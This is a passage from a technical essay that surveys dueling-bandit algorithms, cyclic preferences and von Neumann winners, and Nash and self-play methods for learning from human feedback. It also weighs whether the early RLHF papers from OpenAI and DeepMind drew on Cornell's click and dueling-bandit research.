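RUCB's regret is at most on the order of *K*² + *K* log *T*. The *K*² term doesn't grow with time, but it is large when there are many arms, since 64 arms form 2,016 pairs. A later version, MergeRUCB, removes this term by comparing arms in small batches and merging the batches as arms drop out. Its guarantee requires that at most a third of the arms are uninformative, meaning they lose to all the others and reveal nothing about them.

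Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn against comparing the RUCB bound directly with the earlier bounds. The bounds for Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean depend only on the best arm's smallest gap. The RUCB formula omits the gaps, but its constants depend on them in a different way.

### Double Thompson sampling and the exact lower bound

Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with random draws. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each unknown win rate. If B has won 45 of 100 duels against A, the distribution centres on about 45%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. In each round, the learner draws a value from every distribution and acts as if these values were the true rates. It often tries arms it knows little about, because their draws vary widely, and does so less as evidence accumulates.

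Double Thompson sampling, which Wu and Liu published in 2016, uses this method twice per round. It picks the first arm much as RUCB does, but uses the draws to choose among the possible winners, and then makes new draws to pick the opponent. Its regret is at most on the order of *K* log *T* + *K*² log log *T*. The second term hardly grows with time, since log log *T* is only 2.6 after a million rounds. In 2018, Sui and colleagues considered double Thompson sampling the best method for problems with few arms and MergeRUCB the best for problems with many.

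*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), by Komiyama and others, addressed the constant that the other bounds leave out. To rule out an arm, a learner needs enough duels between it and some arm that beats it, which doesn't have to be the best arm. On the arXiv matrix, ruling out D takes fewer than half as many duels against B as against A, because B beats D by more. But each duel against B adds more than twice as much regret, because B isn't the best arm either, so the total regret is about the same. For each arm, the lower bound uses the opponent that rules it out with the least total regret, then adds up these amounts. The paper's algorithm, RMED, matches this bound in the long run, including the constant.

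### Sparring

Researchers had studied ordinary bandits since 1952 and had many good algorithms for them. In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, which first appeared in 2014, Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2018) looked for ways to use these algorithms on dueling bandits. They assumed that each arm has a hidden utility between 0 and 1 for the user. In their main model, an arm with utility *u* beats one with utility *v* with probability (1 + *u* − *v*)/2, so an arm with utility 0.8 beats one with utility 0.2 in 80% of duels.

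Their simplest method, Sparring, runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, and each copy picks one arm for each duel. The copy whose arm wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. Each copy therefore has an ordinary bandit problem with an observable reward, and both should end up choosing the best arm.

Ailon and colleagues couldn't prove a regret bound for Sparring with standard algorithms. Those algorithms are designed for arms whose average payoffs never change. In Sparring, an arm's payoff depends on its opponent, which the other copy keeps changing as it learns. The researchers couldn't rule out both copies getting stuck on inferior arms.

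Sparring does have a guarantee when it uses bandit algorithms designed for payoffs that change arbitrarily, but the bound grows with the square root of *T*. After a million rounds, the square root of *T* is 1,000, while log *T* is about 14. These algorithms are also slow in practice because they guard against an opponent trying to mislead them. A later variant, Self-Sparring, uses a single algorithm to pick both arms and has a *K* log *T* bound that holds in the long run. As of 2018, Sui and colleagues still listed proving such a bound for any finite number of rounds as an open question.

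Two other methods in the 2014 paper have proofs. Doubler lets only one side learn at a time. It draws the left arm at random from the right arms chosen in the previous phase, so the right side faces a fixed mix of opponents during each phase. Each phase is twice as long as the one before. MultiSBM keeps a separate bandit algorithm for every possible left arm. The current left arm's algorithm picks the right arm, which then becomes the left arm in the next round.

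The table lists what each of the main algorithms assumes and how its regret grows.

| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | Full order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | *K* log *T* / Δ |
| Beat the Mean | Full order, relaxed transitivity and triangle inequality for the best arm | γ<sup>7</sup> *K* log *T* / Δ |
| RUCB | Condorcet winner | *K*² + *K* log *T* |
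| Double Thompson sampling | Condorcet winner | *K* log *T* + *K*² log log *T* |
| Doubler, with a standard algorithm | Hidden utilities | (log *T*)² |
| MultiSBM | Hidden utilities | log *T* |
| Sparring, with a standard algorithm | Hidden utilities | None proved |

### A test of five algorithms

Ailon and colleagues compared their three methods with Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean. Each test had six arms and up to 32,000 duels, and they averaged the results over 400 runs. They combined five sets of utilities with three formulas for the chance of winning, which gave 15 settings, and used the arXiv matrix as the sixteenth. In the easiest setting, the best arm beat every other arm 80% of the time, while in the hardest, it beat the second best only 52.5% of the time.

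Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 settings, although it was the only one of the five without a proof. MultiSBM and Interleaved Filter came next. Beat the Mean did worse than Interleaved Filter overall, even though its guarantee covers more problems. This may be because Beat the Mean uses wide margins and because, with only six arms, Interleaved Filter can't go through many bad candidates.

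The bounds are therefore a poor guide to which algorithm works best over a realistic number of duels. They describe the worst case and leave out constants, which can matter more than the growth rate when *T* is 32,000. The test used simulated duels and didn't include RUCB or double Thompson sampling. In separate experiments with data from a search application, Zoghi and colleagues found that RUCB did much better than Beat the Mean.

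### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

All these algorithms choose from a fixed list of arms. But a ranker that scores documents with a weighted sum of features has a continuous range of possible weights, and a learner can't try them all. In 2009, Yue and Joachims proposed Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent for this case.

1. Start with a set of weights, *w*.
2. Pick a random direction and move a set distance from *w* in that direction to get a second ranker.
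3. Duel the two rankers.
4. If the new ranker wins, move *w* some way in the same direction. Otherwise leave it where it is.

A single duel gives very little information about which direction is better, so the algorithm often moves in a bad one. But rankers in good directions win more often, so on average the weights improve. The distances in steps 2 and 4 are separate settings. The trial ranker has to be different enough for users to notice, while the actual moves can be small so that a few lucky wins don't do much harm.

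The guarantee assumes that every set of weights has a hidden value, and that this value has a single peak and never changes abruptly as the weights change. The chance of winning depends on the difference between two values, for example through the logistic function. Regret then grows at most in proportion to *T*<sup>3/4</sup> and to the square root of the number of weights. The average regret per duel shrinks with the fourth root of *T*, so halving it takes 16 times as many duels. This is much slower than with a fixed list of arms, but no list could cover so many possible rankers.

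Yue and Joachims first tested the method on artificial problems with 50 weights. They compared it with a similar algorithm that was given the exact probability of winning instead of a single win or loss. The two did about equally well, so having only wins and losses hurt performance little. On some problems, their method did better than one version of the other algorithm.

They then simulated a search engine with data from Microsoft. The data had 1,000 training queries with about 50 documents each, and 367 features for each query-document pair. A simulated user chose randomly between two rankings, but was more likely to choose the one with the higher NDCG, computed over the top ten results. For the results below, each step used a sample of 100 queries.

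| Distance to the trial ranker | Distance moved after a win | Average NDCG while learning | Final NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.524 | 0.559 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.537 | 0.568 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.584 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.568 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.571 | 0.576 |

The best final score, 0.595, came from a fairly large trial distance and much smaller moves. Even the worst of the 20 combinations that Yue and Joachims reported ended at 0.557, so the method didn't depend on getting the settings exactly right. But the simulated users judged rankings by the same measure as the researchers and had no position bias. The experiment shows that the algorithm can improve rankings on a known measure, but it isn't evidence that it would do so with real clicks.

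### How well the assumptions fit real comparisons

Six rankers form 20 sets of three. In the arXiv matrix as printed, 4 of these sets violate strong transitivity and 8 violate the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality fails even for sets that include the best ranker, although Yue and Joachims wrote that it holds for this data. A's gap over C is 0.05 and C's gap over E is 0.01, so A's gap over E should be at most 0.06, but it is 0.11. Their proof can allow for such violations with a worse constant, just as γ allows for violations of transitivity.

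Some of the violations may be noise. Measuring a win rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 duels, many of the gaps differ by only a few points, and the matrix has no margins of error. Rounding alone could explain one or two violations. Still, the data give little reason to assume that the gaps follow an exact pattern.

Yue and Joachims expected γ to be close to 1 in practice. Zoghi and colleagues found much higher values in their own tests.

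| Number of rankers | γ | γ<sup>7</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (arXiv) | 1.5 | 17 |
| 16 | 4.85 | 63,000 |
| 32 | 11.6 | 28 million |
| 64 | 47.3 | 530 billion |

With factors this large, Beat the Mean's bound is uninformative for these problems. One tiny gap is enough to make γ very high, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that users' preferences are chaotic. If the best ranker barely beats a second one, and a third beats that second ranker easily, γ must be large. Such cases become more likely with more rankers.

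The assumptions about gaps also proved less necessary than they first seemed. They made the early proofs possible and let Interleaved Filter drop arms without comparing them directly, but MergeRUCB later achieved *K* log *T* growth without assuming transitivity or the triangle inequality. Busa-Fekete and colleagues add that RMED's constant is the best possible both when the arms have a full order and when there is only a Condorcet winner. Knowing that the arms have a full order therefore doesn't reduce regret in the very long run, though it may still help over the shorter periods that matter in practice.

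The K-armed bounds above all require a best arm and fixed chances of winning. In a contextual dueling bandit, the best arm can change with the query. Sui and colleagues note that real problems often have no Condorcet winner, because preferences can form cycles.

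## Theory for preferences that go in circles

A group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each member has a consistent order of preference. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people and three answers.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

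If three people compare answers A, B and C, two may prefer A to B, two may prefer B to C, and two may prefer C to A. No answer then beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. Psychologists have long debated whether one person's preferences can also form a cycle, but a system that learns from many people can encounter cycles even if each person's preferences are consistent.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, tested how often a set of search rankers has a Condorcet winner. They drew random subsets from 136 rankers in a Microsoft data set and simulated the clicks of users looking for general information on a broad topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. The clicks came from a model of user behaviour, so the test can't show how common cycles are among real users.

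### Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners

Theorists have proposed several substitutes for the Condorcet winner.

- The Copeland winner is the arm that beats the most other arms.
- The Borda winner is the arm with the best chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent.
- The von Neumann winner is a random mixture of arms that no arm beats more than half the time.

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. Each arm beats one other, so all three tie as Copeland winners. Against an opponent picked at random from the other two arms, A wins 55% of duels (the average of 80% and 30%), C also wins 55%, and B wins 40%, so A and C tie as Borda winners.

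The von Neumann winner picks A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/2. It has an even chance of beating each arm.

| Opponent | Chance that the mixture wins |
|---|---|
| A | 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.5 |
| B | 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5 |
| C | 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

In a cycle of three, each arm's weight is proportional to the gap between the other two. The gaps are 0.1 between B and C, 0.2 between C and A, and 0.3 between A and B, so the weights are 1/6 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/2 for C. B gets twice the weight of A despite having the worst average record. Against C, A falls 20 percentage points short of an even chance while B exceeds it by only 10, so the mixture needs two parts of B for each part of A to break even against C.

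Adding an exact copy of B makes A the only Copeland winner, because A beats both copies. A also becomes the only Borda winner, with 63% against C's 50%. Yet nobody's preferences have changed, and C still beats A 70% of the time. The von Neumann winner just splits B's third between the two copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this stability crucial because a large set of candidate policies may contain many that behave identically.

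They also give an example with five arms in which arm 4 is both the Copeland and the Borda winner but has no weight in the von Neumann winner. Arm 4 beats arms 2 and 3 60% of the time and arm 5 75% of the time, but loses to arm 1 75% of the time. Arms 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle in which each beats the next 75% of the time. An equal mixture of those three beats arm 4 in 51.7% of duels and arm 5 in 50.8%.

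Such disagreements were rare in the Microsoft data. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference matrices, and in more than 99.9% of them the von Neumann winner gave some weight to a Copeland winner. The vast majority of the mixtures used either one arm or three, and none used more than five.

### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

Imagine a game in which two players each secretly choose an arm, the arms duel, and the loser pays the winner one point. If A beats B 80% of the time, a player who chooses A against B gains 0.6 points on average (0.8 − 0.2). With *P*(*a*, *b*) for this average gain, and *w* and *u* for the probabilities with which the players choose their arms, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives

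$$\max_w \min_u \sum_{a,b} w(a)\,u(b)\,P(a,b) = \min_u \max_w \sum_{a,b} w(a)\,u(b)\,P(a,b)$$

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee herself, and the right side is the least the second player can hold her to. Both players have the same arms and the same chances, so neither has an advantage and both sides equal zero. The first player therefore has a mixture, called a von Neumann winner, that at least breaks even whatever the other player does. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

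If a Condorcet winner exists, the von Neumann winner puts all its weight on that arm, so the concept generalizes the Condorcet winner used in earlier theory.

Dudík and colleagues introduced the von Neumann winner as a new concept for dueling bandits, but it already existed in social choice theory, which studies how groups can make decisions from their members' preferences. Social choice theorists call the same mixture the minimax winner. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, among others.

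### Learning a mixture of policies

For contextual dueling bandits, Dudík and colleagues assume that the learner has a set of policies, which are rules for choosing an action in any context, such as a search query. They treat each policy as an arm. In a duel between two policies, a context is drawn at random, and the actions the two policies choose for it duel. The goal is to find a mixture of policies that beats or ties every policy in the set.

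Such sets can be enormous. A policy with only 30 yes-or-no settings has more than a billion versions. The regret of the earlier dueling-bandit algorithms would grow at least in proportion to the number of policies.

The first of the three algorithms in the paper applies Sparring to two copies of Exp4.P, a bandit algorithm that handles contexts and changing payoffs. With *K* actions, *T* rounds, *N* policies and a chance δ that the guarantee fails, its regret is at most on the order of

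$$\sqrt{K T \ln(N/\delta)}$$

Going from a thousand policies to a billion roughly triples ln *N*, so the bound grows by a factor of only about 1.7. But the algorithm's time and memory grow in proportion to the number of policies, so they increase by a factor of a million.

The other two algorithms avoid going through every policy. Both begin in the same way.

1. For a fixed number of rounds, observe the context and duel two actions chosen at random.
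2. Use these duels to estimate how any policy would do against any other. Only the rounds in which the random pair matches the two policies' choices count. With ten actions, this happens about once in 100 rounds, so each matching result counts 100 times.
3. Find a good mixture for the estimated game with the help of a classification oracle, a routine that receives past contexts with a cost for each action and returns the policy with the lowest total cost. Standard classification software can approximate this.

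SparringFPL and ProjectedGD solve the game differently. In SparringFPL, two players repeatedly ask the oracle for the policy that would have done best against the opponent's earlier choices, with some random noise added. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of one player's choices over all rounds. In ProjectedGD, one player changes its mixture in small steps while the other always plays the best reply.

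To find a mixture that wins at least ½ − ε/2 of its duels against every policy, both need a number of exploratory duels on the order of

$$\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln(N/\delta)$$

SparringFPL makes on the order of *K*<sup>6</sup> ln(*N*/δ)/ε<sup>4</sup> calls to the oracle, and ProjectedGD makes on the order of *K*<sup>8</sup>/ε<sup>4</sup>. With ten actions, a million policies, ε of 0.1 and δ of 0.05, and leaving out constants, the formulas give about 170,000 duels, with 170 billion oracle calls for SparringFPL and a trillion for ProjectedGD. These are worst-case limits, and the paper doesn't test how the algorithms perform in practice. The algorithms are efficient in the sense that the computation they need grows slowly with the number of policies, but the total may still be very large.

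Exploring first and acting on the results afterwards also raises regret, which grows with *T*<sup>2/3</sup> instead of the square root of *T*. After a million rounds, *T*<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000 and the square root is 1,000. Dudík and colleagues argue that fixed exploration is often easier to use, because many companies' systems can't change which pairs they test as results come in.

### Christiano's proposal

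Paul Christiano, who was lead author on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, describes the same kind of game in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post copied on Arbital. Like the search researchers, he prefers comparisons to ratings. His reason is that the right rating for an AI system's action depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done.

He represents a comparison by a function *C*(*a*, *a*′), which is positive if the first action is better and negative if the second is. He suggests improving a model by drawing two actions from it and adjusting the model so that the first does better against the second. If comparisons form a cycle and this process converges, it converges to the minimax equilibrium, which is the von Neumann winner.

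Christiano argues that this is acceptable because no alternative reliably outperforms any action in the mixture. In the example with A, B and C, C beats A 70% of the time but does not reliably outperform it, because A beats B 80% of the time while C beats B only 40% of the time.

For the application he considers most important, he proposes training a model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then using its predictions to train an actor. He expects this to work much better than predicting scores for single outputs, especially early in training, when all the outputs are bad. The 2017 paper also trains a system on predicted human choices, but its predictor first gives each clip a score, so it can't represent a cycle.

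Arbital's copy is undated and doesn't mention any dueling-bandit research, so it doesn't show whether Christiano wrote before the 2015 paper appeared, or whether he knew of it.

### What a reward model does with a cycle

Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time, and a reward model learns from the same number of comparisons for each pair. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A and C the same score and predicts that each beats B 60% of the time, although C actually loses to B 60% of the time.

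The result also depends on which answers people compared. It follows from a proof by Munos and colleagues that, with unlimited data, the fitted scores put answers in order of their average win rate against the answers in the training data. The reward model therefore favours a kind of Borda winner. If B appears twice as often as A and C, A gets the highest score, and if C appears twice as often as the others, C does. (Swamy and colleagues compare reward models to Copeland winners, but their formula adds up margins of victory, so it matches the Borda winner unless every duel is either a certainty or an even match.)

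A small change in people's preferences can also completely change the output of a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer. If A beats B 79% of the time instead of 80%, C scores highest, but at 81%, A scores highest. The policy would switch from C to A, while the von Neumann winner's weight on C would only rise from 49.2% to 50.8%.

Munos et al. and Swamy et al. both argue that a mixture serves a divided population better. In Swamy et al.'s example, half the population prefers each of two options, and a small error in the reward model can lead the policy to choose one of them almost every time. A von Neumann winner is no safer in this case, because an option with an estimated 51% support is the Condorcet winner and gets all the weight. The mixture protects minorities from this kind of error only when preferences form a cycle.

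### Learning by playing against itself

Swamy and colleagues apply the game to reinforcement learning with a method called Self-Play Preference Optimization. Earlier methods, such as Sparring, train two learners against each other. Swamy and colleagues consider this unstable with neural networks, and holding two large models takes a lot of memory.

They prove that one learner can play both sides of the game. If two copies of the same algorithm start out identical, they get the same feedback because the game is symmetric, so they make the same changes and stay identical. Christiano also makes this point in his post.

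1. Let the current policy produce a course of behaviour, such as a simulated robot's attempt to walk.
2. Compare it with a list of recent attempts, typically 10 to 100 of them.
3. Use its record of wins as its reward, divided evenly among the steps of the attempt.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The learner can cycle between policies. In the example with A, B and C, A and C do best against an equal mixture, so the learner chooses them more often. If it comes to choose mostly C, B does best, and if it comes to choose mostly B, A does best. The guarantee therefore applies to the average of all the policies the learner goes through, which gets arbitrarily close to a von Neumann winner. When one policy clearly beats all the others, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*T* instead of the usual 1/√*T*.

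Swamy and colleagues compared their self-play method with a reward model that they kept retraining on new comparisons. A program made the comparisons in all the tests. With three options and cyclic preferences, self-play found the right mixture almost exactly, while the reward model usually led the policy to a single option. When preferences followed a hidden reward, self-play did as well as the reward model or better. It also did better on a task where a simulated robot had to earn as much reward as possible early on and then hold back during the last quarter of the attempt. When they randomly reversed some of the comparisons, self-play did about as well as the reward model on some tasks but noticeably worse on others.

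The 2024 paper acknowledges the link to dueling bandits. It cites Dudík and colleagues' 2015 paper for the von Neumann winner, and Yue and colleagues for framing learning from preferences as a game between two policies. Its table of RLHF methods includes Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent. Alekh Agarwal, one of the 2024 authors, had commented on the 2015 paper.

### Nash learning from human feedback

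Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the game on language models. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. This model can represent cycles because it doesn't score the answers separately.

For each prompt, the policy writes one answer and an opponent writes another. The policy's reward is the preference model's probability that its answer wins, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The opponent is a blend of the current policy π and the starting model μ:

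$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1-\beta}\, \mu(y \mid x)^{\beta}$$

The policy plays against itself when β is 0 and against the starting model when β is 1. Munos and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of their algorithm, Nash-MD, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium instead of circling forever, so there is no need to store and average old policies. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*. Because the game includes the penalty, this equilibrium is closer to the starting model than a pure von Neumann winner would be.

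They trained the preference model on 92,820 of OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. At its best, it matched people's choices on about 78% of held-out comparisons, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. Another language model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged summaries from the trained policies. The table shows how often it chose a summary from each version of the method over one from standard RLHF.

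| β | Preferred to RLHF (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 56.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 |
| 0.625 | 43.6 |
| 0.75 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 14.8 |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to 2.3 points. The best result looks good partly because it is the highest of several, and Munos and colleagues say they didn't aim to show that one approach is superior. Self-play beat RLHF 74% of the time on the measure used in training, which combines the smaller preference model's output with the penalty. PaLM 2's comparisons showed no such advantage, so part of that gain may come from fitting the training measure too closely.

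The version with β at 0.125 beat all 13 other models in the comparison, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Some of the other models formed cycles. For example, RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat a version with an averaged opponent, and that version beat RLHF. But all three margins were only about one percentage point, well within the error.

Munos and colleagues mention dueling bandits only briefly, as a problem that later work extended to reinforcement learning. They cite neither Dudík and colleagues' paper nor the 2009 paper by Yue and colleagues, although Rémi Munos co-authored the RUCB paper. They discuss related results by Wang, Liu and Jin, whom *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits with first considering this form of the problem. The survey also treats a Nash equilibrium and a von Neumann winner as the same goal. A later theoretical paper, *Provably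 Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), cites both Nash learning and Direct Nash Optimization, a method for language models.

### The case for a single reward score

If one set of scores explains everyone's choices, the highest-scoring answer is also the von Neumann winner, and the game adds nothing unless only some policies are available. The game's main advantage therefore depends on how often cycles occur. Swamy and colleagues programmed cycles into their tests, and Munos and colleagues don't report any in their summary comparisons. The preference model's two-percentage-point lead could have other causes, such as the ease of judging two summaries side by side.

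Fitting a score also averages out noise, which probably explains why the reward model did better on some of the tasks with reversed comparisons. Scores take less computation to use, since a preference model needs at least two answers to the same prompt before it can reward either. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a reward model may also find the von Neumann winner on average if researchers retrain it often enough on new comparisons from the current policy.

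Scores and win rates can rank two policies differently even when preferences have no cycles. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One policy always gives the middle answer. Another gives the best answer a third of the time and the worst answer otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score (0.73 against 0.69), but people prefer the first policy's answer 50.5% of the time.

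Which policy is better depends on what the scores measure. If they measure how much an answer helps someone, an occasional excellent answer can make up for several poor ones, and the average score is the right goal. But Bradley–Terry scores come only from how often people choose one answer over another. As with interleaved votes, that frequency may not reflect how much better the chosen answer is. Christiano was willing to discard the strength of preferences in most of the applications he had in mind.

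## What the laboratories' papers cite, and what later histories say

The papers that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published cite earlier work, sometimes describe what they took from it, and give reasons for asking people to compare outputs. They are more direct evidence of whether research on clicks and dueling bandits influenced RLHF than shared formulas, which can't show influence either way.

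### How much a citation can show

A citation shows that researchers knew of a work when they finished their paper, but they may not have known of it when they designed their method. Researchers sometimes cite work they discovered late, or that a reviewer asked them to mention.

The wording around a citation is often more informative than the citation itself. Christiano and colleagues began their discussion of related work by listing ten studies on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, from which readers learn little more than that such studies exist. They said more about two papers by Akrour and others, from 2012 and 2014, writing that their own algorithm follows the same basic approach and then explaining how it differs.

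Ziegler and colleagues were similarly specific about the source of the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting model. They took it from two papers by Jaques and others, one of which was about learning from people's implicit preferences in conversation. OpenAI borrowed the penalty from that paper, not the idea of implicit feedback, as the title alone might suggest.

A missing citation is weaker evidence. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both trained reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula or its version for four options, but neither group cited Bradley and Terry. Both groups built on the 2017 paper, which did cite them. Researchers often stop citing the origin of a method once it has become routine. A missing citation is stronger evidence when a paper discusses a subject to which the uncited work clearly belongs and cites other examples.

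### Five reference lists from 2017 to 2020

Two works from 2018 belong to the same series as these three papers. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained systems on nine Atari games by combining comparisons with recordings of an expert player. The other is a research agenda for reward modelling by DeepMind researchers. The table shows what the five reference lists include.

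| Work | Laboratory | Dueling bandits | Learning from clicks | Preference-based reinforcement learning before 2017 | Bradley and Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | DeepMind, OpenAI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agenda for reward modelling, 2018 | DeepMind | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | OpenAI | No | No | No | No |
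| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI | No | Yes | No | No |

In the 2018 Atari paper, "dueling" refers to a design for a neural network that estimates the value of actions and has nothing to do with people's comparisons.

None of the five lists includes work on dueling bandits, and only one includes research on clicks. Each of the four later works shares two or three authors with the 2017 paper, so the lists aren't independent, and the reading habits of a small group could explain much of the pattern.

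The reference lists also changed as the research moved from games to language. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues named the work by Akrour and others as the basis of their approach. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues cited none of that work, only the 2017 and 2018 papers that had built on it. If such a clearly stated influence could disappear from the references in two years, a weaker one could too. The 2017 list is therefore the best place to look for early influences.

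The table ends in 2020, so it leaves open what the laboratories cited in later papers, such as the one on InstructGPT.

### Where the Cornell research would have fitted in 2017

Christiano and colleagues cited more than 40 works. Two passages in their paper deal with subjects on which the Cornell researchers had also worked.

One passage in Christiano and colleagues' paper is about using people's preferences to optimize things outside reinforcement learning. It gives four examples: an interactive design program, a website where people bred pictures together, a method for designing animations by Brochu and others, and a system for breeding Super Mario players. Joachims's search engine and Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent would also have fit. Christiano and colleagues could have added them in a few words, so they probably either didn't know this work or didn't connect it with their own. The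 evidence is weak, because they were giving examples rather than a complete list, and because all four examples involve people shaping a design or a character, which differs from clicking on search results.

The other passage is about which pairs of clips to show people. Christiano and colleagues drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had three reward models predict the winner of each, and showed contractors the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They compared this method to work by Daniel and others on learning rewards, and wrote that it would be better to choose pairs by the expected value of the information, again citing Akrour and others.

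Dueling-bandit algorithms also choose pairs, but they do so to keep regret low, which wasn't a concern with paid contractors. Choosing pairs carefully brought little benefit, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Ibarz and colleagues tried it the following year and dropped it because it did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model.

The researchers also had a financial reason not to look for more efficient algorithms. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they concluded that reducing the feedback further would bring diminishing returns.

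For their formula, they cited sources much older than the research on search engines. They cited Bradley and Terry's model, Elo's chess ratings, and the Luce–Shepard rule from mathematical psychology, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of options. Ziegler and colleagues later used a version of this rule for four texts.

DeepMind's agenda suggests that users may find it easier to reveal their preferences through choices than to describe them, and cites a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Joachims and colleagues had also used Samuelson's theory of revealed preference to interpret clicks. The two lines of research therefore share another older source, though neither need have taken the idea from the other.

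### Possible indirect routes

The Cornell work could have reached OpenAI through research on preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues followed that research and named two groups whose work they took as a model.

Akrour and others had learned a reward from comparisons and then optimized it, but only on small problems and with a reward that was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues kept the basic approach but used a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm that could handle Atari games and complex simulated robots. They also had people compare short clips instead of whole courses of behaviour, which gave them roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

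Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli supplied the form of the question in their 2012 paper, in which a person compares two stretches of behaviour. They assumed that the person prefers behaviour closer to an unknown target policy's, and they tested the method with answers simulated by their own model. Christiano and colleagues dropped that assumption and had real people make the comparisons.

The dates allow for an indirect influence. The earliest paper by Akrour and others that Christiano and colleagues cited appeared in 2011, nine years after Joachims's paper on clicks and two years after the first papers on dueling bandits. Brochu and others published their work on animation in 2010, and Fürnkranz and others published a formal framework for preference-based reinforcement learning in 2012.

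But citations of the Cornell work in these papers wouldn't establish an influence on OpenAI on their own. Something specific would also have to pass from Cornell through these papers to OpenAI. If Akrour and others had taken a way of fitting rankings from Joachims, for example, it would have been in the part of their method that Christiano and colleagues replaced. Christiano and colleagues kept the more general idea that comparisons can replace scores, which psychologists had used since the 1920s.

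Research on dueling bandits overlapped with research on preferences in reinforcement learning. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the 2012 framework that Christiano and colleagues cited in their 2017 paper and the 2018 survey of dueling bandits by Busa-Fekete and colleagues. The survey came out too late to have influenced the 2017 paper.

The acknowledgements suggest ties to reinforcement learning rather than search. The people Christiano and colleagues thanked for reading drafts included Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who had co-written a paper on inferring rewards from scores, but none of the Cornell researchers.

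### The laboratories' own reasons for comparisons

The laboratories mostly explained their use of comparisons by describing problems they had run into themselves. If they had taken the case for comparisons from research on clicks, their explanations might have reflected that research.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. They also tested whether comparisons help the learner when human inconsistency isn't a problem, by replacing the human judge with a program that knew the true reward. In one version, the program reported which of two clips had earned more reward. In the other, it gave the exact total for each clip, and they trained the reward model to predict these totals by minimizing squared error.

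On the simulated robots, with 700 labels per run, training on comparisons worked much better than training on exact totals, even though a total contains more information. Christiano and colleagues thought this was because the rewards varied so much in size. As an invented example, suppose three clips earn 1, 2 and 100 points. Predicting 90 for the best clip gives a squared error of 100, while swapping the scores of the other two gives a total squared error of only 2. Training on totals therefore mostly reduces errors on large rewards, while a comparison of the two small ones penalizes the wrong order directly.

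On Atari, with 5,500 labels per run, neither method was consistently better. The researchers had clipped the Atari rewards, so the model had to predict little more than whether a reward was positive or negative. The advantage of learning from comparisons therefore depended on the task and on how the researchers scaled the rewards.

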